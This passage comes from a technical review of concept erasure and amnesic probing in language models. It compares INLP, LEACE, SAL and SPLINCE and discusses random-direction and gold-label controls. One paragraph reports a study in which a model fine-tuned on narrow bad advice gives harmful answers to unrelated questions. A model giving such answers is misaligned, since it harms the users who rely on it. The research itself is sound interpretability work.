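Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the damage in two further ways. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the test activations vary, and it was 739 before any erasure. Cosine similarity compares each activation's direction before and after the edit, where 1 means no change and 0 means that the two are at right angles. These are the results for BERT on sentences with no masked words:

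| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions projected out, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions projected out, mean projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Fall in rank, INLP | 629 | 617 | 198 |
| Fall in rank, mean projection | 12 | 16 | −17 |
| Fall in rank, LEACE | 31 | 34 | 9 |
| Cosine similarity, INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
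| Cosine similarity, LEACE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity, as many random directions as INLP | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The 779 directions that INLP removed for grammatical relations overlap, since the layer has only 768 dimensions. The fall in rank is a better measure of how much INLP removed, and by that measure about 110 directions remained.

The random-direction control projects out $m$ random directions from a layer of $d$ numbers. An activation then keeps on average a share $1 - m/d$ of its squared length, and its cosine similarity to the original is about $\sqrt{1 - m/d}$. For 240 directions this gives 0.83, which matches the measured value. However, 779 random directions span the whole layer, so projecting them out sends every activation to zero. The measured similarity of −0.04 can only be rounding error, because an orthogonal projection never has a negative cosine with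 the original. The control therefore left no directions for grammatical relations and three for fine part of speech, while INLP left about 110 and 122. A control of the same effective size would have removed 629 and 617 random directions, respectively.

The table also shows the rank rising by 17 after mean projection, although no projection can raise the rank of a set of activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed some noise. A more likely explanation is that NumPy does not count any direction whose size falls below a cutoff proportional to the largest one. If the projection shrinks the largest direction, the cutoff drops and more of the small directions count. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence of how much information a method destroys.

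The last two cosine figures for LEACE are probably in the wrong order. In the matching random control, removing 45 directions supposedly gave 0.99 and removing 12 gave 0.97, but the formula predicts the reverse. If we swap both pairs, LEACE scores 0.92, 0.89 and 0.95, and stays closer to the original than mean projection does on all three concepts.

The short biographies labelled with gender and profession allow a more direct measure, which is how well a classifier still predicts profession after LEACE has erased gender. Belrose and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and that refitting the classifier on the erased activations brought it back to 78.1%. Some of this loss would be expected even if LEACE removed only gender, because gender helps to predict profession in these data. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession correctly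 fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, then rose to 0.158 after refitting, so some of the regained accuracy probably came from cues related to gender.

If R-LACE's search finds the difference between the class means, it deletes the same direction as LEACE and should do about as well on this test once the classifier is refit. INLP may not do as well, because it had to delete far more directions to hide gender in the biographies, and each of them could carry information about profession.

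### Why a probe uses the wrong features

INLP can also damage the main task because its probe's direction can depend on main-task coordinates that the probe doesn't need. Kumar and colleagues proved this for probes trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest examples.

An example with part of speech and topic shows why. Suppose the activations are:

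- nouns about sport at $(1, 0.5)$ and nouns about finance at $(3, -0.5)$
- verbs about finance at $(-1, -0.5)$ and verbs about sport at $(-3, 0.5)$

A probe that uses only the first number has a margin of 1, set by the sport nouns and the finance verbs. These two groups also differ in topic, so tilting the probe to $(0.89, 0.45)$ moves both further from the boundary and widens the margin to 1.12. The other two groups move closer, from 3 to about 2.5, but remain outside the margin, and accuracy stays at 100%.

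Projecting out the tilted direction mixes the concept coordinates with the main-task coordinates, and Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't separate them again. If the probe relies only on the main-task coordinates, the first round damages the main task and leaves the concept untouched.

The proof assumes a widest-margin probe and neatly separated coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three tasks, each with a concept to erase:

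- deciding whether one sentence contradicts another (concept: negation words such as "nobody")
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user (concept: the author's gender)
- judging a tweet's sentiment (concept: the author's race)

A fourth, synthetic task was to spot sentences that contain a number word, with sentence length as the concept to erase. For each task, the researchers trained the main classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the labels, and then froze the classifier. An erasure that removed only the concept should not have affected the classifier.

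INLP greatly reduced task accuracy. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and task were correlated at all in the data used to fit INLP. On both tweet tasks, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic task, it eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, including zero, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In one synthetic run where the two labels agreed on 80% of the examples, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The classifier had originally ignored length, but the projections had mixed it into the features that the classifier reads.

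Running INLP until no probe beats chance also destroys information about correlated concepts. For example, if most nouns come from texts about sport, topic alone predicts part of speech better than chance, so INLP can't finish erasing part of speech until it has removed that topic information too.

### Does the argument apply to LEACE?

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. LEACE uses the class means instead of training a probe, and these means depend on all the examples, not just those near a boundary. In the example above, if both topics are equally common among nouns and among verbs, the class means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. LEACE then changes only the first number and leaves the topic unchanged. Mean projection does the same, as does R-LACE if its search succeeds.

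This protection disappears when the concepts are correlated across the whole data. Suppose the first number is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second is 0.5 for sport and −0.5 for finance. Nouns and verbs are equally common, but 80% of nouns come from texts about sport and 80% of verbs from texts about finance. The noun mean is now $(1, 0.3)$ and the verb mean $(-1, -0.3)$. LEACE has to remove the difference between them, and its formula works out to

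$$r(x) = (0,\; x_2 - 0.3\,x_1).$$

It deletes the first number and subtracts from the second whatever part of speech predicts about it.

| Word | Share of words | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, sport | 40% | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Noun, finance | 10% | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.8) |
| Verb, sport | 10% | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.8) |
| Verb, finance | 40% | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.2) |

The sign of the second number still gives the topic, but the two common kinds of word are now much closer to zero. Real activations are noisy, and if the second number also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, a network that uses only its sign would get the topic right 95% of the time before the erasure and 80% afterwards. If the association were 90% instead of 80%, accuracy after the erasure would be 67%. This network never used part of speech, so LEACE can produce the false positive that Kumar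 and colleagues describe, though by a different mechanism.

INLP destroys more information than LEACE in this example, because it deletes the correlated concept, topic, while LEACE only weakens it. INLP's first least-squares probe uses only the first number, because that number is the part-of-speech label, so the first round removes it. The topic number still predicts part of speech 80% of the time, so the next round removes that as well.

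Whether this counts as damage is debatable. If topic predicts part of speech, information about topic is also information about part of speech, and linear guardedness requires removing whatever a linear probe could use to predict part of speech. But the amnesic test is meant to show what the network would do if it had all the information about a word except its part of speech, and that would include the topic. For that purpose, the loss of topic information is damage, but it results from the goal of linear guardedness rather than a flaw in LEACE.

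He et al. give a formula for how much a linear reader loses. Let $\beta$ be the share of examples with the task label when the concept is present, minus the share when it is absent. In the example, 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs are about sport, so $\beta = 0.6$. Suppose a linear score separates the task classes by the same distance $\Delta$ whether or not the concept is present. After guarding, examples that follow the association are only $(1 - \beta)\Delta$ apart, while the exceptions are $(1 + \beta)\Delta$ apart. In the table, the distance between sport nouns and finance verbs shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and the distance between sport verbs and finance nouns grows from 1 to 1.6. Most examples follow the association, so the overall effect is usually a loss.

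In the chest X-rays from New Zealand, where LEACE erased information about whether a chest tube was present, $\beta$ was about 0.77. As the formula predicts, collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. Comparisons between patients with and without a tube accounted for 73% of the linear probe's loss. The face photographs showed the same pattern, with the loss concentrated in the most strongly associated pairs of attributes.

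When a neural network was trained on the erased X-ray activations, its AUROC for collapsed lung fell by only 0.021, compared with 0.176 for the linear probe. Most of the information about the lung therefore remained, but in a form that a linear probe can't use well. The later layers in an amnesic test are nonlinear but aren't retrained, so we can't infer from either figure how much they would lose.

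The LEACE variant from He et al. equalises the means only within each task class, so it would leave the example's topic number unchanged. A probe could still guess part of speech from topic with 80% accuracy, which may be acceptable if the aim is to isolate part of speech. But the variant needs topic labels, and it can protect only the concepts the researcher thought to label.

It is possible to measure the overlap between two labelled concepts before running the test. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score how well a probe recovers each concept by how far its loss falls below that of the best constant prediction. They then erase concept $i$ with LEACE and measure the relative drop in concept $j$'s score:

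$$r_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{m_j(\text{after erasing } i)}{m_j(\text{before})}.$$

In the example with noise, erasing part of speech lowers topic's score by about 47%, using squared error. Pont and Garth also train a transformation that reduces the overlap before another method does the erasing. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task and concept by 21.89 points on average, with about the same leakage. But a frozen network may not be able to use the transformed activations, so for amnesic probing the score is more useful than the transformation.

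### When a smaller edit does more harm

The usual measures of damage, such as cosine similarity, give most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so a high cosine similarity can't show that an erasure was harmless. Suppose the first number of an activation is $\pm 10$ and the second is $\pm 0.1$. Deleting the second number leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with the original activation. But if a later unit multiplies the second number by 100, the edit has removed everything the unit was responding to.

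The same objection does not apply to LEACE, although LEACE also minimises mean squared change. Belrose and colleagues prove that, among the affine erasers that guard the concept, LEACE minimises this change under every weighting of the directions, including those that put all the weight on one direction. It therefore makes the smallest mean squared change to any linear score a later layer might compute, even one that depends on a direction with very little variance.

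Still, the smallest possible change can be large, and a smaller change in a score can affect behaviour more than a larger one. In the noiseless table, a network that answers "sport" whenever the second number is above 0.3 is right about every word before erasure. LEACE moves the sport nouns to 0.2, below the threshold, and accuracy falls to 60%. Multiplying LEACE's output by 1.56 moves the sport nouns to 0.31, and the network is right about every word again. Part of speech is still linearly guarded, because multiplying equal means by the same number keeps them equal. Yet the mean squared change in the second number is larger, 0.14 compared with 0.09 for LEACE alone.

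Erasers that delete the same directions can differ in how much they disturb a fixed network. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from seven language models and found that SAL increased prediction error more than LEACE did in every model, although both methods deleted the directions that separate the class means. They attribute the difference to SAL damaging other information. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models relied on part of speech.

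### Protecting another concept

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, build protection for a second concept into the eraser. Their method, SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), takes a label $Y$ to protect as well as the concept $Z$ to erase, and requires

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

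The first equation is the usual condition for linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between the activations and $Y$ unchanged. SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change that satisfies both. If $Z$ and $Y$ are yes-or-no labels, a solution exists unless their covariances with the activations point along the same line.

SPLINCE deletes the same directions as LEACE, so it preserves no more information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refit without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either method. SPLINCE only rearranges what is left, which can help a classifier that has fixed weights or is trained with regularisation. They checked this on the X-rays, where refit linear probes scored within 0.009 of each other after the two methods.

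Holstege and colleagues tested fixed weights by editing the last layer of three Llama language models. They aimed to erase gender stereotypes about professions, such as associating "plumber" with men, while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how strongly the stereotype and factual gender scores each affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". All three erasers nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rose for each unit of factual gender.

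| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 15.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| SAL | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 12.1 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| SPLINCE | 24.3 | 33.2 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the factual effect stronger than LEACE did in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models it made factual gender matter more than it had originally. That may be welcome when removing bias, but it is another unwanted change in a causal test. Holstege and colleagues also say that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where amnesic tests often intervene, and that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

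Using SPLINCE in an amnesic test has a more basic problem. Suppose we erase part of speech from the words in the noiseless table and protect topic. SPLINCE sends the sport nouns to about $(0.38, 0.31)$ and the sport verbs to $(1.5, 1.25)$, with the signs reversed for finance. Now compare two networks that predict the topic. One ignores part of speech and answers "sport" when the second number is above 0.3. The other relies entirely on part of speech and answers "sport" when the first number is positive.

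| Network | Before erasure | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores part of speech | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Relies on part of speech | 80% | 50% | 100% |

LEACE makes the network that ignores part of speech appear to rely on it, and SPLINCE prevents this error. But SPLINCE also hides the other network's reliance on part of speech, and even improves that network's accuracy. Before erasure, the first number varied with topic only because part of speech did. To keep that covariance after erasing part of speech, SPLINCE has to add information about topic to the first number, which is the one this network uses.

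Protecting the label that the network is supposed to predict is therefore circular, because the eraser preserves the signal whose loss the test is meant to detect. It is more defensible to protect a different concept that could explain a drop in performance, chosen before seeing the results, but information about that concept can still leak into the directions under study. SPLINCE is safer as a check on a positive result than as evidence for a negative one. If performance falls after both LEACE and SPLINCE, damage to the protected concept is a less likely explanation, as long as SPLINCE hasn't badly distorted the layer. If it falls only after LEACE, then either LEACE harmed the protected concept or SPLINCE restored a signal that the network had been getting from the erased concept.

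## When does a drop in performance show that the network used the concept?

Performance can drop after an erasure because the network lost the concept or because the erasure did other damage. Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls to distinguish these causes, and BERT's results passed both for several concepts. However, later experiments with the same concepts produced much smaller drops, and both controls are easier to pass than they appear.

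### The two controls

The random-direction control deletes as many random directions as the erasure did. If this lowers performance as much as the erasure, the drop is no evidence that the network used the concept. If it lowers performance less, the number of directions removed can't fully explain the drop. The erased directions may still have mattered for some reason other than the concept, because the control doesn't test what they contained.

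The gold-label control restores the concept after erasure. Elazar and colleagues give each value of the concept, such as "noun" or "verb", its own list of 32 initially random numbers. They attach the true label's list to each erased activation, extend the word-prediction layer to accept the longer input, and train the lists and this layer while the rest of the network stays frozen. If accuracy doesn't return to its original level, the erasure must have destroyed something that the labels can't replace. If it does, they take this as evidence that losing the concept is enough to explain the drop, but concede that the erasure may still have removed unrelated properties that the network can do without once it has the labels.

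### The original results for BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model's top prediction was the right word. In the main experiment the words were not masked, so BERT only had to reproduce a word in its input. It did so about 94% of the time before erasure.

| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech | Named entities |
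|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 738 | 585 | 264 | 133 |
| No erasure | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.00% |
| INLP | 7.05% | 12.31% | 61.92% | 83.14% |
| Same number of random directions | 12.31% | 56.47% | 89.65% | 92.56% |
| INLP, then gold labels | 73.78% | 92.68% | 97.26% | 96.06% |

For all four concepts, erasure with INLP hurt performance more than removing random directions did, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that all four are important for predicting words. The evidence is strongest for part of speech. Erasing the coarse tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions, and supplying the gold labels then raised accuracy above its original level.

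The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing random directions alone cut accuracy to 12%, so removing the concept could lower it only a little further. Providing the gold labels also restored only part of the lost accuracy, so INLP must have destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of directions removed.

Full restoration in the gold-label control would mean about 97 or 98% accuracy rather than the original 94%, because extra labels and extra training also help an undamaged network. When Elazar and colleagues gave both to BERT without erasing anything, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. With coarse part of speech, accuracy in the control reaches this higher level. With fine part of speech it falls about 5 points short, and with grammatical relations about 24.

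They also masked the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, and it was right 57% of the time. INLP again lowered accuracy more than random removal did for part of speech (to 33% against 55% for the coarse tags, and to 6% against 25% for the fine ones). For grammatical relations, INLP and random removal both left an accuracy of exactly 4.67%. The procedure had called for removing 820 directions, more than the layer has, so both probably deleted everything. The word-prediction layer would then give the same answer for every input, and that answer would be correct 4.67% of the time.

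### The 2025 rerun

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test for three of the concepts and added mean projection and LEACE. These are their results for BERT with unmasked words.

| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random directions, matched to INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
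| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random directions, matched to mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random directions, matched to LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

With INLP, random removal reduced performance more than targeted removal did for grammatical relations and fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link for either concept, and that the rerun did not reproduce the original finding for fine part of speech.

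That conclusion is probably too harsh on INLP, because for these two concepts the random control deleted all or nearly all of the layer, while INLP did not. The score of 4.67% is the same floor as in the original masked test. In the original study, accuracy was 56% after removing 585 random directions and 12% after removing 738, so a control that removed the right number, about 620, might leave accuracy at about 45%. INLP's scores of 9% and 15% are well below that.

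Mean projection and LEACE don't have this problem, because they remove at most 45 directions, and removing that many random ones lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Targeted removal did clearly more harm for all three concepts. The pattern was the same with masked words, where LEACE reduced accuracy from 57% to between 38% and 50%, while the matched random controls stayed above 56%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but say the repeats they tried gave similar results.

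Erasing grammatical relations therefore still lowered performance, but by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original study. Grammatical relations looked the most important of the three concepts with INLP, but fine part of speech did with both mean projection and LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking the concepts this way, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each one.

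LEACE's smaller drops still matter, since a fall from 94.12 to 86.82% means that BERT makes more than twice as many mistakes. But they may not reflect the true size of the effect. Mean projection and LEACE should leave the same linear information in the layer, yet mean projection lowered accuracy twice as much for grammatical relations. The difference must come mostly from how the fixed word-prediction layer responds to the two edits, and LEACE's drop could include some of the same disturbance.

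### Erasing at one layer and at every layer

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, but erased part of speech at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12, while INLP hurt it most at layer 6. They take LEACE's result to mean that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and argue that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to the concept because INLP removed 360 dimensions.

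The disagreement may come more from the random control than from INLP. When Elazar and colleagues ran INLP at each layer on unmasked words, they also found the largest effect of coarse part of speech at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points after they subtracted the harm done by removing random directions. Belrose and colleagues matched their random control to the 18 tags, not to the 360 dimensions INLP removed. Their peak at layer 6 may therefore be where losing that many dimensions of any kind harms BERT most.

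A peak at layer 11 also doesn't prove that BERT relies on part of speech mainly there. Later layers can rebuild the concept from the rest of the sentence after an early erasure, but almost no layers come after layer 11. The peak also depends on the task. Elazar and colleagues found that part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12 when words were masked.

To stop later layers from rebuilding the concept, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. It isn't enough to fit an eraser for each layer of the original network and then apply them all, because erasing at the first layer changes the activations at the second. Scrubbing therefore works through the network in order:

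1. Fit LEACE on the first layer's activations and apply it.
2. Run the erased activations through to the next layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser on the activations that result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

INLP is unsuitable for this because it does so much damage at each layer that the network's output would collapse into gibberish.

They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, using tags from an automatic tagger. The table shows the average number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of text. Better predictions need fewer bits. The random control removes a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

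| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

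Random erasure raised the models' loss by at most 0.09 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it by 1.04 to 2.93. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

But after LEACE, three of the Pythia models (160M, 6.9B and 12B) predict text worse than the unigram baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use the preceding words and the topic of the text, so it should do better than a predictor that ignores context. To do worse, it has to give low probabilities to common words. This suggests that scrubbing disrupted more than these models' use of the concept. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, but many small edits can together push the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on.

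The increase is therefore a poor estimate of how much these three models relied on part of speech. The LLaMA models and Pythia 1.4B stay below the baseline, so their results are more credible, though some of the increase could still come from disruption. With SAL, all seven models do worse than the baseline.

Scores near the bottom of a scale are hard to interpret in other uses of scrubbing too. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small translation and parsing models on sentences where phrases such as "on the table" only ever described a direct object. They then tested the models on sentences where such phrases described an indirect object, and found a part of each network that handled more than 90% of these new sentences. Scrubbing phrase boundaries from this part reduced its accuracy to almost zero in both tasks.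 Scrubbing grammatical relations did the same in parsing, but not in translation. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the networks depend on syntax. The translation result is some evidence that scrubbing doesn't always ruin performance. However, they counted an output as correct only if all of it matched, so a moderate disruption that changed one word in each sentence would also have produced a score of zero.

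### Random directions are easy to beat

A random direction in a layer of $d$ numbers carries on average $1/d$ of the layer's variance, which is about 0.13% for BERT. Directions that researchers learn from labels usually carry more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), one learned direction carried 1.63 to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations. Random directions averaged 0.049 to 0.259%, and none of the 500 samples matched the learned one. Deleting the learned direction therefore changes the activations much more than deleting a random one, even though both edits remove one dimension.

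For this reason alone, removing a direction can reduce performance more than removing a random one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which a fixed probe identified the language of a text from a model's activations. Removing random directions left the probe at 100% accuracy. Removing the directions along which the activations vary most reduced its accuracy substantially in three of the models, even though those directions were found without language labels. A refit probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The test measured a probe's accuracy, not the model's behaviour, but the model's later layers are also fixed and could be just as sensitive to these removals.

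Erasing a concept's subspace can also damage other behaviours even when erasing a random subspace has no effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a language model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Projecting out a small "persona" subspace throughout training reduced the share of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The random control showed that the persona subspace mattered, but not that only one behaviour depended on it.

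Several studies use stricter comparisons. Jiang matched the variance as well as the number of directions, by removing only random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of network and task, removing such a direction eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the probe's direction reduced one network's accuracy by nearly a third on a task that involves counting nested brackets, and the amount of variance removed can't explain that difference.

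This check covers only one direction at a time. When a method deletes a large part of a layer, Jiang recommends comparing it with random removal of the same number of dimensions, using a number small enough that random removal does little harm. In the bracket task, deleting 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions removed 93% of its accuracy above chance with INLP's directions and 59% with random ones. Deleting 32 dimensions removed 83% and 4%, which is far better evidence. The evidence is weaker for an LSTM, an older kind of network, because deleting 32 random dimensions already removed 28%. Elazar and colleagues made a similar comparison for BERT by plotting accuracy after every round of INLP. Targeted removal reduced accuracy faster than random removal, so their result doesn't depend only on when INLP stopped.

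It's also possible to construct the comparison direction in the same way as the real one, but with meaningless labels. *SteerCheck* (2026) does this for steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations instead of removing it. It compares the real direction with three kinds of control:

- random directions
- random directions within the eight dimensions that vary most
- the average of the same paired differences that produced the real direction, after flipping the sign of each one at random

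For erasure, the equivalent of the last control would be shuffling the concept labels and computing the difference between the new class means. That difference is sampling noise, which is largest where the activations vary most, so its direction tends to carry more variance than an ordinary random one. Suppose one direction in a layer of 768 numbers has variance 100 and all the others have variance 1. A random direction has a variance of about 1.1 on average, while a direction from shuffled labels has about 11.

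Even when a control matches the variance removed, the erased directions may have mattered because of a correlated concept. In one relevant experiment, Elazar and colleagues gave every word type an arbitrary label, shared by all occurrences of that word, and used INLP to erase these labels from BERT. This reduced performance more than removing random directions did, but less than erasing the real concepts did. They considered the control unsuitable because predicting the labels requires knowing which word is which, so erasing them removes information that word prediction needs. But erasing part of speech also removes some information about word identity. The experiment therefore suggests that this loss caused part of the drop seen when part of speech was erased, and that removing random directions is too weak a control.

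Another option is to erase a related concept and compare the effects. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses such a control in models trained on two languages. To test whether a model uses the directions learned from one language to find answers in that language, the paper compares removing them with removing directions learned from the other language, directions from a separately trained model, and random directions. In the amnesic test, a researcher could compare erasing part of speech with erasing topic, or a word's position in the sentence. If erasing topic did as much harm, and the two sets of directions overlapped, we couldn't tell from the drop after erasing part of speech which of the two concepts the network had used.

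A control is a useful test only if it also has some visible effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a learned direction at all 80 layers of a language model reduced a behaviour called derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one set and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses in each set, but left derailing almost unchanged, at 19 and 23.

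### Retraining can hide other damage

The gold-label control supplies the labels and also retrains the word-prediction layer, so either change could be responsible if accuracy returns.

In the rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, most of the reported gain of more than 96 points came from retraining, which repaired BERT's word-prediction component. They had to remove part of that component to add the labels, and this nearly destroyed its accuracy. After LEACE had erased grammatical relations, the intact component scored 86.82%. The altered component scored 0.11% at first and 96.58% once it had received the labels and been retrained.

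The final scores can still be used to compare the methods, because the labels and training were the same for each. After mean projection and LEACE, accuracy returned to 96.6–96.8% for every concept. After INLP, it reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations and 92.2% for fine part of speech. INLP had therefore destroyed information that the labels and training could not replace.

When words are masked, the labels also give the network new information. BERT has to infer a hidden word's part of speech from context, and before the erasure a linear probe could predict the fine-grained tag only 78% of the time. The gold label is always right, and it narrows down what the hidden word could be. In the original study, accuracy was 57.0% before fine-grained part of speech was erased and 59.5% after it was erased and the labels were returned. Even when INLP had apparently deleted the entire layer,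 labels for grammatical relations raised accuracy from 4.67% to 20.46%.

A drop in performance can pass both controls even if the network never used the concept. In the earlier example, part of speech predicts topic 80% of the time, but the network ignores part of speech and answers "sport" whenever the topic number is above 0.3. LEACE reduced its accuracy from 100% to 60%. If the two numbers are part of a layer of 768 numbers, removing one random direction hardly changes the topic number, so the drop passes the random-direction control. Retraining lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0, which restores accuracy to 100%, so the drop also passes the gold-label control.

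The control works better when an erasure completely destroys the correlated information. In this example, INLP would delete both numbers. Given the part-of-speech labels, the retrained layer could only guess "sport" for every noun and "finance" for every verb, which is right 80% of the time. Since this is below the original 100%, the control correctly shows that INLP damaged information other than part of speech.

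Retraining the same layer on the erased activations without the labels, or with shuffled ones, would catch the first error. In the example, accuracy would return to 100% without any labels, so the labels can't be what restored it. If accuracy returns only with the true labels, that is better evidence that the network used the concept. It still isn't conclusive, because the labels might be a proxy for a correlated concept that the erasure removed.

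### Do the mistakes fit the missing concept?

The total drop in accuracy is only part of the evidence, because a network that has lost part-of-speech information should make particular kinds of mistakes. Elazar and colleagues examined the mistakes in predicting masked words after erasing coarse part-of-speech information.

| Hidden word | No erasure | Random directions | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.3% | 83.5% | 16.6% |
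| Particle | 96.4% | 95.7% | 18.7% |
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 72.9% | 4.3% |
| Verb | 46.7% | 44.9% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 38.9% | 34.3% |

The largest drops are for determiners, particles and conjunctions. These classes have few members, so knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. BERT also began to predict words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before erasure and 3,982 times after. We would expect these results if BERT had lost part-of-speech information, and removing random directions did not produce the same pattern of drops.

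Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a similar pattern with much smaller edits. Mean projection and LEACE each reduced accuracy on determiners by 68 points, while accuracy on nouns fell by 5 points with mean projection and rose by about 1 with LEACE. Neither method changed accuracy on verbs. Their sample seems to have been small, since the results for conjunctions move in steps of 20 points, as they would with five examples.

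Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time, such as whether a word is a determiner, by running INLP for 60 rounds. Removing random directions instead lowered performance by at most 0.9 points. Performance fell by 5.9 points when they erased the distinction for determiners, 3.9 for punctuation and 3.6 for prepositions and similar words, which is good evidence that BERT uses these distinctions. For nouns, numerals and adjectives it fell by 1.0 to 1.2 points, which is too close to the random control to show much.

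## When does an unchanged performance show that the network did not use the concept?

If performance doesn't change after an erasure, the network may not have been using the concept, or the erasure may have left enough of it for the network to use. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried amnesic probing on a task whose answer depends on two known concepts. Erasing the concepts, separately or together, made almost no difference to the performance of the models that were good at the task.

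### Erasing the answer itself

The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single noun phrase. "Some dogs bark" follows from "some poodles bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't follow from "no poodles bark". The answer depends on two features:

- the lexical relation, which is whether the new phrase is more general than the old one, more specific or unrelated
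- the monotonicity of the context, which is whether the surrounding words allow a step to a more general phrase (as "some" does) or to a more specific one (as "no" does)

Rozanova and colleagues tested five BERT and RoBERTa models. They applied INLP to the single activation that each model's final classifier takes as input. They erased each feature, then a combined label covering all six pairings of the two features, and finally the correct answer. The table shows the two models that did well on the task. Both got about 80% of the answers right before any erasure. HELP is a dataset of similar inferences used for extra training.

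| Erased label | RoBERTa with HELP: probe accuracy | Change in task accuracy | RoBERTa, double fine-tuning: probe accuracy | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
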